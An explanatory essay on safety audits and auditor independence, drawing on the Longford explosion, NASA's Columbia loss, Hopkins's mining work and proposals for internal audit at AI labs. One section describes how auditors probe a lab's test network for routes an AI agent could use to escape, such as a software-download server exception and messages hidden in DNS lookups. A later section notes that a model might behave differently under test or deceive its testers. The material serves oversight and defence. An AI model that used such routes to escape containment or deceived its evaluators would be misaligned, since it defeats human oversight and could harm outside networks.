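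On the morning of 25 September 1998, the pumps stopped, and operators struggled for hours to restart them while the cold liquid kept flowing. One of the vessels, a heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100°C, cooled to about −48°C, which made its steel brittle. Soon after noon, workers got some hot oil moving again. The sudden heat stressed the cold steel, and the vessel cracked open. A cloud of vapour drifted about 170 metres to some gas-fired heaters and caught fire. Peter Wilson and John Lowery died, eight other workers were injured, and Victoria's gas supply stopped for about two weeks.

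The state government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers. The coroner later drew on its report in *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*. The Commissioners concluded that the workers could have prevented the explosion by shutting off the cold liquid once the pumps would not restart. Neither the operators nor their supervisors knew this. Esso's training had not covered the danger, and the current operating manual didn't mention a loss of oil flow. An out-of-date manual had an instruction to shut down the absorbers if the oil stopped, but it didn't explain the hazard and nobody was using it.

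A standard hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, would probably have exposed the danger. In a HAZOP, a team works through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if conditions departed from the design. The team uses prompts such as "no flow", "low temperatures" and "high level" to look beyond familiar problems. Esso had carried out HAZOPs on Gas Plants 2 and 3, and Exxon had instructed its subsidiaries to do them on plants more than 20 years old. Esso included a HAZOP of Gas Plant 1 in each annual budget from 1995 to 1998 but never did it. Hopkins says in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion* that Esso put it off because of the cost. The Commissioners could find no satisfactory explanation.

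They thought it inconceivable that a HAZOP would have missed the factors behind the accident. This may be a little strong, since a team studying a modification in 1997 noticed that liquid from the absorbers could spill into the oil stream, as it did before the explosion, but dismissed this as insignificant. Still, a full HAZOP would have required a team to ask what would happen if the oil stopped flowing.

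Other risk assessments at Gas Plant 1 did not fill the gap. In 1994, assessors concentrated on equipment breakdowns and operator error, because they expected a HAZOP in mid-1995 to deal with problems in the process itself. Esso reassessed its highest-risk sites every three years, so Gas Plant 1 was due again in 1997. But in 1996 Esso put all its sites on a five-year cycle, which delayed the next assessment to 1999.

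In March and April 1998, about six months before the explosion, a team audited how well Esso was applying Exxon's safety management system. The system had 11 elements, and Esso's version consisted of about 140 manuals and other documents. The team reported that Esso had applied the system successfully and that managers were closely involved. Hopkins calls this a clean bill of health from Exxon.

He names two things the auditors missed. They examined the incident reporting system but didn't notice that staff weren't using it for major process disturbances, even those that caused a shutdown. They also missed the absence of the HAZOP. Then on 28 August, four weeks before the explosion, the flow of hot oil stopped and ice formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch, but nobody filed a report. The Commissioners thought a report would probably have led Esso to discover the danger.

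The Commissioners concluded that the audit team's method must have been flawed because the team had missed serious failings in risk assessment, training and operating procedures. That inference doesn't establish exactly what the team asked or examined, but a check of the system could plausibly have ended in praise. Esso had a risk assessment manual, a HAZOP programme, finished studies of the neighbouring plants, and money in the budget for the outstanding one. An auditor checking only whether Esso had a system for assessing risks could have answered yes. Asking for each plant's hazard study would have revealed that Gas Plant 1 didn't have one.

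Senior managers at Esso also received good news. In *VIC*, a report for the news agency AAP, Gale (1999) quotes Hopkins, who said the general manager's summary of a major audit at Longford was "basically everything's OK". Hopkins thought that people dislike passing on bad news, so they leave it out when they summarise information for their superiors. He repeated the point in an interview, IChemE's *The Long View on Longford* (2018). Esso's spokesman, Ron Webb, replied in 1999 that Hopkins had relied on transcripts of other witnesses and had very little understanding of how the plant operated.

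Hopkins's explanation may account for lesser problems that never reached the top. It can't account for the missing HAZOP if the auditors never noticed that it was missing, because a summary can only leave out what is in the full report. Exxon's investigators recognised the omission after the explosion. According to Hopkins, in *A Corporate Dilemma*, a draft of their report, which the coroner seized shortly before they left the country, listed the missing HAZOP as a contributing factor. Their final report didn't mention it.

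The Commissioners accepted that the design of Exxon's system might be world class, but found serious failings in how Esso put it into practice. They also found the system's language hard to understand and thought its administration had become detached from work in the field.

An auditor who started from Esso's own list of major accidents would still have missed the danger, because nobody at the company had listed the possibility that a vessel could become brittle when the hot oil stopped flowing. The auditor therefore has to check first that every part of the site has a recent hazard study. Interviews would have helped only if the auditor already understood the danger. Esso's operations manager later said he had had no idea that losing the oil flow could be hazardous, and he might have told an auditor so quite calmly.

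### What other investigators found

In late 2005, a huge fire broke out at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Allford quotes the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, which concluded that audits there had "focused on whether a system was in place" and had not tested how good the system was or checked whether people were using it. The regulator ranked some things above auditing, including a clear understanding throughout the organisation of the major accident risks and the equipment that controls them. Without that understanding, a company would struggle to set a useful scope for its audits.

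Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, looked for such criticisms systematically. They analysed 44 reports on major accidents and picked out statements about what could have happened differently, in order to work out what investigators expect of an audit. They identified nine types of failure, which they put into four groups:

- Auditors misjudged the importance of threats, so the audit did not give people an accurate understanding of the danger.
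- Audits did not lead to timely action on known problems that were getting worse.
- Audits did not help people manage problems effectively, and there was confusion about their purpose and scope.
- Audits did not focus enough on threats. Auditors neglected critical hazards, concentrated on paperwork instead of operations, or missed a threat while praising the company's performance, which the researchers call "failing silently".

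The Longford audit is a clear example of silent failure. Like Rae and Alexander's four cases, the 44 reports all concern accidents, so the analysis is more useful as a source of questions about a planned audit than as evidence of how often audits fail this way. Investigators also know that an accident followed, which makes a missed clue look more obvious than it was.

*Audit masquerade*, a paper by the same researchers, examined 327 corrective actions, the steps that a company takes or plans in response to audit findings. Hutchinson discussed the research on the podcast The Safety of Work, and the episode notes describe a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety. Rae co-wrote both papers as well as the study of probative blindness, so this work is not independent support for his earlier argument.

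A company can try the exercise on its own records by counting how many of last year's corrective actions changed a critical control or the way people carry out a dangerous job, and how many changed only a document. If none of 50 actions affected a critical control, either the controls are in excellent condition or the auditors hardly looked at them. The count can mislead, though, because some documents matter for safety. A written procedure for a loss of oil flow at Longford might have saved two lives, but it would have counted as only a document change.

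Scoring can make the problem worse. The weaknesses that Blewett and O'Keeffe identified in safety audits, as summarized by Allford, include paperwork for its own sake, problems with scoring, and auditors who lack competence or independence. Allford adds that scores often affect the rewards of individuals and sites. Suppose an audit of the chlorine plant has 20 equally weighted items, and the plant passes all but the valve test. It scores 95%, although its most important control doesn't work. Rewriting an old procedure is worth as many points as repairing the valve and probably costs much less, which matters if a manager's bonus depends on the score. The company can avoid this by reporting each critical control separately, so that good marks elsewhere can't hide a failure.

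### When documents are good evidence

One reply is that documents are legitimate evidence, and usually the quickest and least disruptive kind to check. An auditor can read five years of valve tests in an hour, while a test against full flow might interrupt production for a day. Records also cover nights, weekends and past years, when the auditor wasn't there.

The reply is right about missing documents. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that 95% of plants with a sound valve have a complete test log, and that 80% of plants with a stuck valve have one too, because technicians sign the log without doing a proper test. If the chance of a stuck valve is 20% before the audit, an incomplete log raises it to 50%, while a complete log lowers it only to 17.4%. The auditor therefore learns much more from an incomplete log than from a complete one.

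An auditor could have discovered the missing HAZOP at Longford without leaving the office, by asking for the study of each of the three plants. Reading the operating manual would also have shown that it contained no safe temperatures for the heat exchanger. The auditors could have found these serious weaknesses in the documents if they had known which documents mattered for a major accident, so their failure can't be explained simply by too much time spent reading and too little spent inspecting the plants.

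A document is better evidence that a control works when it would be hard to produce if the control didn't work. If a valve's own sensor records its position every second during a test, a complete trace is fairly strong evidence that the valve moved. A ticked box is much weaker evidence, and a policy stating that technicians test valves is weaker still, since someone could have written it before any valve was tested.

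For many controls, it makes sense for auditors to read the documents first and use them to decide what to test. Gaps and odd patterns in the records are obvious places to start testing. But auditors should also test some controls whose records look perfect, because a plant that produces records to satisfy auditors will have very tidy ones.

### How risk grows while compliance stays the same

An audit score can stay constant for years while the plant becomes more dangerous, because equipment ages, staff leave and people begin to use the plant differently. *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery* describes in detail how all of these changes happened at Gas Plant 1.

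By 1998 the plant was 29 years old. In 1992, Esso added a new route for moving liquid out of its absorbers, to recover more ethane. A hazard study covered the transfer itself but not its effects on vessels further along in Gas Plant 1. Esso made further modifications in 1993 and 1996 without any hazard study. The automatic valves from a modification proposed in 1997 didn't work as planned, so operators adjusted valves by hand, and nobody assessed the risks of doing so.

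The new way of running the plant also lowered temperatures, which set off alarms so often that operators came to see the alarms as a nuisance. One operator who had run the absorbers at a high level the night before the explosion was following what had become normal practice, and he saw no danger in it.

Meanwhile, Longford had fewer people who might have noticed. In 1992, Esso moved its plant engineers from the Longford area to Melbourne, about two hours' drive away. Between 1993 and 1998, the number of supervisors and associated staff at Longford fell from 25 to 17, and the number of maintenance workers from 67 to 58. Esso didn't assess the risks of moving the engineers or of giving operators more responsibility under fewer supervisors.

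How much each change contributed is less clear. The Commissioners thought the loss of engineers on site had a lasting effect, but found that the way Esso handled its maintenance cuts had not contributed to the accident. Hopkins disagrees about maintenance. An important valve had gone unrepaired for two weeks, leaving operators to control the flow by hand, and he attributes the delay to cost-cutting and Esso's focus on everyday injuries. Either way, a company's audit criteria and score could stay the same through all these changes.

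The chlorine plant shows how large the effect might be. With a good valve, it had a major release about once in 5,000 years. Suppose the plant doubles its deliveries, so the hose bursts once in 25 years instead of once in 50. The valve also ages until it fails on one burst in 20 instead of one in 100. A major release now happens about once in 500 years, ten times as often as before. Technicians still test the valve every six months and sign the log, so the plant still complies fully. If it then cuts staff and leaves nobody standing by during deliveries, the danger increases again, and an auditor who checks only the valve log won't see that either.

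Auditors can look for this kind of drift by asking what has changed since the last audit. They can compare the number of deliveries, the age of the equipment and the number of people on shift with the figures that engineers assumed when they chose the controls. They can also check for trends in test results, which a record of only passes and failures would hide. If the valve took 8 seconds to close four years ago, then 10, 12 and 14 seconds in the years since, it has passed the 15-second test every time but will probably fail the next one.

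### An example from AI testing

An AI lab faces the same choice of scope when it audits its tests of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a lab is testing how well its agents (AI models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) can hack into other systems, and it claims that the agents cannot reach systems outside the test. If the barrier around the test machines fails, an agent might attack a real company's network.

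Auditors who check on paper whether a lab isolates its AI agents during tests might begin with the lab's network policy, which forbids outside connections during tests. A diagram shows a firewall to block unwanted traffic between the test machines and the internet. One engineer has signed off the firewall's settings and another has reviewed them. The documents all agree, so the auditors report no problems. They have good evidence that the lab intended to isolate its agents, but much weaker evidence that it succeeded.

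To audit the control itself, auditors first need to state what it must do. They might require that no message from a test machine reaches any system outside the test network, and that every attempt to send one alerts the security staff within a minute. The control would then fail if a message got out or if a blocked attempt set off no alert.

The auditors set up their own server on the internet, so that a successful escape won't harm anyone. They log in to a test machine with the same permissions as an agent and try to contact the server directly. The firewall blocks the attempt and an alert arrives. They then try less obvious routes, including DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. A lookup can carry a short message inside the name being looked up, but the firewall blocks this too.

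Next, they notice that the test machines can install software through an internal server that downloads files from the internet. They ask it to fetch a file from a server they control, and the request gets through, so the lab's claim is false. The firewall was working as its approved settings specified, but those settings included an exception for the software server, and nobody had asked whether an agent could get out that way.

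The auditors also need to check that their tests can detect an open route, which they can do by running the same tests from a machine that is supposed to have internet access. If no message arrives from that machine either, something is wrong with the test, and the missing message from the test machine doesn't show that its route is blocked.

Suppose the chance of an open route was 20% before the audit, the document check would catch 10% of open routes, and the practical tests would catch 70%. A clean result would lower the estimate to 18.4% if it came from the document check and to 7% if it came from the practical tests. These rates are guesses, and practical tests can't rule out a route that the auditors didn't think of but an agent might find.

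The barrier can also become less adequate without any change to its settings. A route that was too difficult for last year's model may be easy for a new one that is better at hacking. The lab should repeat the tests whenever it changes the network or starts testing a more capable model, even if the documents about the barrier are still accurate.

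## Choosing auditors and protecting their independence

The auditors who found a way out of the AI lab's test network needed logins, several days of work and the freedom to report that the lab's claim was false. A manager who controlled any one of these could have produced a clean audit by withholding it, without asking anyone to lie. The auditors' position in the company affects whether they can find a weakness and whether their finding reaches someone with power.

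It helps to check independence in parts, because a company can get some of them right and others wrong.

| Part | What to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Who can hire or remove the head of audit | The chief executive can do it alone, or audit heads tend to leave soon after critical reports |
| Pay and budget | Who sets the auditors' bonuses and pays for their time | The site under audit funds the audit, or auditors earn more when production rises |
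| Recipient | Who gets the full report | Directors see only a summary by the managers under audit |
| Self-review | Whether auditors designed or run what they are auditing | An auditor's signature is on the procedure in question |
| Access | What auditors can see without the site manager's permission | The site chooses the records and the people to interview |
| Escalation and publication | What auditors can do when a manager objects to a finding | Nobody can remember an auditor taking a dispute higher |

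A director can check most of these in a day from contracts, the bonus scheme, the audit budget and the list of people who received the last report. Escalation is harder to judge. If no auditor has ever taken a dispute to someone above the manager involved, the managers may have accepted every finding, or the auditors may have learned not to argue. Asking each auditor privately about the last finding they dropped, and why, would help show which explanation is right.

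The American rule allows the engineer who runs the chlorine unit to audit it alone. That engineer does badly on every row except access, but has better access than any outsider and knows which records to distrust.

### Safety staff at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and breached the shuttle's heat protection. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to tolerate it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the programme's safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools for a fuller assessment.

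The investigators found safety staff largely silent in the reviews before launch and the meetings that managed the flight. They had expected these staff to be deeply involved. They had also expected an agency where any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, as NASA had described in its first briefings.

They traced this partly to money and authority. In the early 1960s NASA had a reliability office, funded by the human space flight programme, but it was gone from the organisation chart by 1963. After three astronauts died in the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, Congress required separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programmes they oversaw. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident of 1986, recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, have direct authority over safety throughout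 the agency and be independent of the programmes.

NASA created a headquarters office within months. Its head reported to the right person but never got direct authority over safety work around the agency, which still depended on other programmes and centres for funding. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. It recommended central funding, which NASA had still not introduced when Columbia was lost 13 years later.

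In the late 1980s, NASA's safety office looked independent on the organisation chart. NASA had changed who received the office's findings but left its budget much as it was. The General Accounting Office's reviewers could see the problem by asking where the office's money came from.

The evidence that funding kept safety staff silent is less direct. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also blamed schedule pressure, years of tight budgets and a habit of treating past success as proof of safety. If the safety staff believed that foam was harmless, as their colleagues did, a separate budget would not have changed their minds, but it would have made speaking up less risky for anyone who had doubts.

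Engineers who do have doubts may still have no way to make anyone act on them. While Columbia was in orbit, a group called the Debris Assessment Team studied the foam strike. The investigators thought the team was well led and had the right expertise, but it had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. They considered this the most compelling reason why communication about the debris was so poor.

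Formal independence did not guarantee a warning either. In 1967 Congress had also created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which had nine senior advisers, at most four of whom could be NASA employees. In November 1996, as NASA was transferring most shuttle work to a single contractor, the panel concluded that the streamlining had not inadvertently created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the wish to cut costs was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk, and found that NASA's safety organisation was not independent enough. The panel may have been right in 1996, since many effects of the contract came later. In that case the mistake would have been to keep relying on its conclusion after experienced engineers had changed jobs.

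### Who can stop a launch

In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, suggested that a launch should need "three keys", held by NASA, the contractor and an independent safety group, so that the safety group could stop any launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not think this was perfect, but agreed that an independent group should be able to halt flight preparations or intervene after launch.

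In an outline reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the investigators proposed a safer organisation in which an independent technical authority would have complete control over the shuttle's requirements and over waivers (permissions to fly without meeting a requirement). A separate safety organisation would have authority over safety oversight at every level. NASA was to prepare a detailed plan for both before the shuttle flew again, and then report to Congress every year on its progress. The journalist Warwick quotes the investigators' chairman, Hal Gehman, who identified the organisational cause as NASA's loss of "its system of checks and balances".

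These powers to decide go well beyond an auditor's power to report. An engineer who refuses a waiver can prevent an accident immediately, while an auditor who finds a bad waiver six months later must rely on others to act. But anyone who has approved a waiver has a stake in its being harmless, and would be reviewing their own work if they later audited the launch decisions. A company that gives its safety specialists a veto therefore still needs auditors who don't hold it, and part of their job should be to examine how the specialists use it.

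### Hopkins's case for a second chain of command

*Submission to the Inquiry into Coal Mining Industry Safety* (Hopkins, 2022), written for a parliamentary committee in Queensland, is mainly about whom safety specialists report to. Its chief example is Grosvenor, a coal mine owned by the mining group Anglo American, where a methane explosion seriously injured five men in 2020 after the gas had repeatedly exceeded its permitted level.

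An Anglo American executive in London was accountable for overseeing catastrophic risks across the group. That executive's department had written a standard on preventing gas explosions underground, but it didn't enforce its standards. Technical experts in Brisbane answered to the head of the Australian business, and could advise the mine but not overrule it. At the mine, the ventilation officer answered to the mine manager, who was under constant pressure to produce coal. Queensland law gave ventilation officers safety duties of their own but also put them under the manager's "direction and control". Grosvenor had five ventilation officers in the 19 months before the accident. Hopkins's inquiries suggested that they soon realised they lacked the resources and influence to do the job.

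For example, the head of technical services in Brisbane recommended drilling three horizontal holes to drain methane from a coal seam above the one the miners were working. The mine's general manager agreed and put them in an action plan. In a later risk assessment, the mine reduced the number to two. Under time pressure, workers then abandoned one hole partway through and never started the other. Hopkins gives this as one reason the worked-out area was dangerously full of gas.

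The experts did have the right to audit. A team from Brisbane audited the mine every six months against the company's own system, and head office audited the management of catastrophic hazards every three years to assure Anglo American's board that controls worked. Hopkins concludes that either the auditors missed the problems or managers did not act properly on what they found. Missed problems would mean a low detection rate, while a poor response by managers would be a failure of authority that better auditors could not have fixed. He doesn't establish which happened, and he warns that his simplified organisation chart rests on incomplete information.

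Hopkins's remedy is a second chain of command, running from specialists at the mine through those in Brisbane to an executive in London. The specialists at the mine would work alongside its managers and sit on their committees. But more senior specialists would have the final say on their pay and promotion, and no bonus would depend on the company's commercial results. If a ventilation officer disagreed with a mine manager, the officer could take the dispute up this chain and, if necessary, have the chief executive hear both sides. The executive in London could go to the board at any time without the chief executive's permission, and the board would make or confirm that executive's appointment. In an article by Safety Solutions, Hopkins similarly argues that a chief risk officer needs the power to impose rules as well as a reporting line to the chief executive.

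Hopkins calls the result an internal regulatory body. Operators of British nuclear sites similarly use the term "internal regulators" for employees who inspect and challenge the people running the plant, while the national regulator does its own inspections. Employees with this title are not necessarily independent. One whose bonus rose with a reactor's output would be in much the same position as the safety staff at NASA's field centres.

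### How good is the evidence?

Hopkins supports his proposal with the cases of three companies that suffered disasters. The most persuasive is Vale, whose tailings dam (a dam that holds back mining waste) collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil in January 2019. Vale's iron ore division had one group of specialists who managed the dams from day to day and another who could have checked their decisions, but both groups answered to the division's management. An independent investigation led by a judge concluded that a second line of defence outside the control of the division's executive could have reduced the shortcomings that led to the collapse.

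After two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing made its engineers report to a chief engineer instead of its business units. The change was part of a $2.5 billion settlement with prosecutors, so it reflects what the two sides could agree on and is weaker evidence that this reporting structure makes aircraft safer.

BP's reorganization after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010 comes closest to a test of the idea. Before the blowout, its drilling engineers answered to local business managers. Afterwards, the company created a safety and operational risk function with several hundred employees, whose director reported to the chief executive. Its staff worked inside the business units and sat on those units' management committees, but their superiors in the risk function decided their pay and promotion. Hopkins reports that BP had not had a major accident since, and that the company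 credited the new structure.

Twelve years without a major accident are weak evidence that the change at BP worked, just as they would be weak evidence about the chlorine plant's valve. To use invented figures, suppose BP would have had a major accident on average once every 20 years without the change, and that the change, if it worked, halved the rate. The chance of 12 years without one would be about 74% if the change worked and 55% if it made no difference. Someone who began by thinking both equally likely should now put the chance that it worked at about 57%. BP would need a far longer record, or a far larger improvement, for its own history to show whether the change worked. BP may also have become more careful in other ways after a disaster that nearly destroyed it.

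A strong central system does not guarantee safety. Esso was applying one designed by Exxon at Longford. The shuttle programme was also highly centralised, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this could stifle independent analysis from below. Hopkins could fairly reply that he wants a second line separate from production, not just more power at head office. His argument gives little support for centralising engineers under the executive responsible for output.

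A better test would compare many companies, including ones that had no disaster. Balu's *The Organisational Salience and the Perceived Influence of Operational Safety Professionals* examines Hopkins's hypothesis directly. Hopkins developed the hypothesis from his analysis of the 2005 Texas City explosion, where he argued that BP's decentralised structure had contributed to a "blindness to major risk". As its title indicates, Balu's paper focuses on safety specialists' standing in the organisation and their perceived influence. Both are sensible things to study, since Hopkins's mechanism works only if specialists can change decisions. But perceived influence is only an indirect sign of safety. The Brisbane expert, for example, might have felt influential when the general manager accepted three drainage holes.

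Companies could study those decisions more directly by reviewing every case from the past two years in which a specialist recommended a stronger control and a manager preferred a cheaper or quicker option. For each case, they could record whose choice prevailed and what had happened to the control six months later. They could then compare sites with central and local reporting lines using dozens of these disputes, without needing as many disasters.

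### What independence costs

The first argument against a separate reporting line is that auditors from outside a plant may lack local knowledge. An auditor from head office may not know that a chlorine plant's valve sticks mainly in wet weather, or that one technician always signs the log for another. Esso's Longford gas plant lost similar knowledge after the company moved its plant engineers to Melbourne, and an auditor based that far away would also have trouble noticing changes at a plant.

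Managers may also stop confiding in safety advisers who report to the board. A plant manager who worries about the valve might mention it over lunch to an adviser who works for the plant, and the two might have it repaired within a week. If the adviser's notes go straight to the board, the manager has a reason to keep quiet until the repair is finished, or altogether. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) draws on research by Merhout and Havelka into audits of company computer systems, which found that honest communication and mutual trust are among the factors that make an audit succeed.

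Separate auditors could hear less from managers but more from other employees. A technician who knows that the manager has told everyone to skip valve tests is unlikely to tell an adviser who works for that manager. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could receive such reports because they are independent of management, and that confidentiality is less of a problem with them than with outsiders because they work inside the company. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on who knows about the danger.

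Hopkins proposes that specialists work at the site while someone elsewhere decides their pay. This keeps them close to the equipment but doesn't remove their ties to colleagues there. They may also help make decisions that will later be audited. For the audit itself, a company can combine people who know the plant with people who don't depend on it.

Suppose a local engineer would notice 80% of the serious weaknesses at the chlorine plant but report only half of those, because some would embarrass friends or a boss. An outsider would notice only 45%, all of which the engineer would also notice, but would report 95% of what they noticed. The table shows the results if the chance of a serious weakness is 20% before the audit.

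| Who does the audit | Weaknesses the report writer knows about | Share of those reported | Detection rate | Chance of a weakness after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 80% | 50% | 40% | 13.0% |
| Outsider alone | 45% | 95% | 43% | 12.5% |
| Both, with the engineer fully open | 80% | 95% | 76% | 5.7% |
| Both, with the engineer holding back half of what only the engineer noticed | 62.5% | 95% | 59% | 9.2% |

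On these invented numbers, the knowledgeable auditor and the independent one perform about equally poorly alone. The mixed team does much better, even when the engineer is only partly open, as long as the outsider writes the report. If the engineer decided what went into it, the team's detection rate would fall back to about 40%. The local member should explain how the plant works and where its records are misleading, and the outsider should decide how serious a finding is.

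The local member also shouldn't judge their own work. At the chlorine plant, the engineer who designed the valve test could show the team how it works, and someone else could decide whether it proves the valve would close against a full flow.

Auditors can also lose their independence gradually. An auditor who visits the same plant for ten years learns a great deal about it, but also makes friends there and gets used to its oddities. Replacing half the team at each rotation keeps some of that knowledge and brings in people who will still question things like a switched-off alarm. Replacing everyone too often causes other problems, as Grosvenor's succession of ventilation officers suggests. New auditors who use the old checklist will also miss whatever it omits.

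An auditor's next job can affect the audit. An engineer who spends two years in the audit department and then returns to work for the manager of the chlorine plant has a reason to be gentle with that manager. Site managers who audit each other have a similar reason, because the manager they audit this year will audit them next year. A company with three or more plants can at least avoid direct swaps by having the first audit the second, the second the third, and the third the first. Companies can also promise auditors a next job that the managers they audit don't control.

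### Schuett's case for internal audit at AI labs

At an AI lab, the managers who want to release a model are often the ones who tell the board it is safe. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that labs need an internal audit function, by which he means the third line of the three lines model, not just any check carried out by employees.

Schuett's main argument is that internal audit can keep directors better informed. Most directors who aren't executives work part-time, so they rely on executives for information and may hear only what the executives think they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account, which may rest on a flawed method. Schuett cites as a warning the dispute at OpenAI in November 2023, when directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman,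 and most of them then left the board. The directors who dismissed him reportedly felt that he had withheld information and even lied to them. Schuett notes that many details were not public and that nobody can tell what an audit function would have changed.

He also gives several reasons why a lab's model evaluations could mislead its board. Staff may not have tested for a dangerous ability. A model may act differently in real use than in a test. The people who test a model during development are often the ones building it, and they want to release it. And a capable enough model might deceive its testers.

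For the second of these, Schuett suggests that auditors try to predict later evaluation results from an initial set. If they predicted that a model would refuse 99 of 100 dangerous requests in a new setting and it refused 70, the board would know not to rely on the first figure. For the third, auditors could sit in on staff discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations.

Auditors could also check whether the lab follows its own safety framework. When Schuett wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all committed in their frameworks to pause if safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. A pause would have been extremely expensive, so the people judging the safeguards had a strong incentive to find them adequate. Schuett thinks auditors could detect superficial compliance by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents. As with the lab's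 firewall, they would also need to test some of the safeguards themselves.

The research he cites associates internal audit with stronger financial controls, less fraud and better financial performance. None of these outcomes involves rare catastrophes, and the association may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. His proposal is a reasonable one to borrow from other companies, but it has not been proven to prevent AI disasters.

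### The limits he concedes

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay could be in a company's own interest, citing the roughly $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak, because a safety auditor checking for catastrophic risks might have passed over a factual mistake in a demonstration. A better justification for the friction is that a flawed safeguard could harm people outside the company.

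Senior managers can also capture the auditors. Even where auditors formally report to the board, executives find informal ways to influence their work, and Schuett describes staying independent as a constant challenge for every internal audit function. He therefore also wants outside auditors, independent red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and ethics boards. Using outsiders also creates problems when the lab selects and pays them.

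His third limit is that few candidates understand both frontier AI and auditing. A team that can't recognise a bad evaluation will produce clean audits however independent it is. Schuett suggests hiring some auditors to train in AI and some AI governance specialists to train in auditing. That would combine the same two kinds of knowledge as the mixed team at the chlorine plant.

He concludes that these limits don't outweigh the benefits. He doesn't measure either, so the conclusion depends on how bad one thinks the board's existing information is. A board that already hears from several candid and competent sources would gain less than one that hears only from its chief executive.

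### How a lab could arrange it

Gomez and colleagues consider whether a lab should employ all its auditors, hire an outside firm to do everything, or combine an internal head of audit with outside specialists. Employees need the fewest security precautions because they already work inside the company, but readers of the audit may doubt their independence. An outside firm raises fewer doubts about independence but more concern about leaks. They see advantages in the combination because the internal head can control how much sensitive material each specialist sees.

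The combination also gives different people different kinds of independence. A specialist hired for one audit has no career at the lab to protect, but may hope for another contract. The head of audit decides who gets that contract, so a captured head could choose agreeable specialists year after year. The board should therefore appoint the head and check which specialists the lab stopped using and what they had found.

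Access is the hardest part to arrange, because the evidence an auditor needs may include model weights and details of how to get past the lab's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information:

- structural, such as safety policies and organisation charts
- procedural, such as control designs and internal reports
- operational, such as incident records and interviews with staff
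- technical, such as logs, code and model evaluations

An auditor with only the first two could confirm that the lab has a rule for releasing models, but would struggle to find out whether anyone followed it. The planted-fault test by Marks and colleagues, though small, also suggested that technical access matters. Gomez and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by giving auditors different levels of access, having them work in a secure "clean room", or limiting how long and how fast they can retrieve material. Such limits are reasonable if they apply to copying. If the lab also chooses which logs auditors can open, it shows the sign of failure in the access row, whatever its security reason.

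How quickly audit results go out of date also affects staffing. Gomez and colleagues judge that the results of model audits date quickly, because people find new ways around a model's safeguards, while those of governance audits last longer, because decision rights change less often. They rate audits of the systems around the model in between. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that a lab could sensibly keep a few technical auditors working continuously on models and call in governance auditors once or twice a year, or after a reorganisation.

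### What labs claim and what outsiders know

Schuett concluded from public information that none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit function, though he noted that companies might have structures they hadn't made public or called by other names. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues were still writing about how labs could begin internal auditing.

Labs did have teams with related jobs. Schuett mentions OpenAI's Preparedness team, which managed catastrophic risks, and a council at Google DeepMind concerned mostly with the company's ethical principles. A team that manages a risk can't also serve as the third line. Anthropic had set up a team to show how the company's own methods for controlling models could fail. This is much closer to an auditor's task, but it doesn't make a team independent, because the research managers it criticises could still decide its budget.

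A published charter for a lab's internal audit function can show who appoints the head, who receives the reports and what the auditors may see, but not whether the lab follows those terms. A lab could tell outsiders more, without revealing anything dangerous, by disclosing how many access requests managers refused last year, how many disputes reached the board, and whether any finding delayed a release. A lab that released a new model every few months but reported no disputes in three years would need to explain why.

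## Sampling the work itself

Even an independent auditor with full access can't examine everything. A chlorine plant may issue a thousand work permits a year, and an AI lab may run hundreds of thousands of tests. Auditors therefore need field sampling, which means examining a selection of actual jobs, equipment, shifts or system logs, not just documents about them.

Sampling is for things that exist in large numbers, such as permits, deliveries and log entries. If a plant has a single shut-off valve, the auditors should test it.

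### How many items to examine

A permit to work is a form that authorises one hazardous job, such as opening a chlorine pump. It states what workers must shut off first and who has checked that they did. Suppose 2% of a plant's permits have a serious defect, such as a signature for a check that nobody made. One permit chosen at random has a 98% chance of being sound, and two have a 96% chance of both being sound. If a fraction q of the items is defective, the chance that n random items include no defect at all is

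(1 − q)^n

If 2% of the permits are defective, auditors need to check 149 permits to have a 95% chance of catching at least one defective permit.

| Share of items that are defective | Items needed if auditors recognise every defect | Items needed if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The last column assumes that auditors miss half the defects in the items they check. This has the same effect as halving the defect rate, so it roughly doubles the required sample size.

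An auditor might review 30 permits in a day. If all 30 are clean, the formula rules out only defect rates above about 9.5%. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean items gives nearly the same answer, here 10%.) A plant where one permit in 20 is defective would pass this check about 21% of the time.

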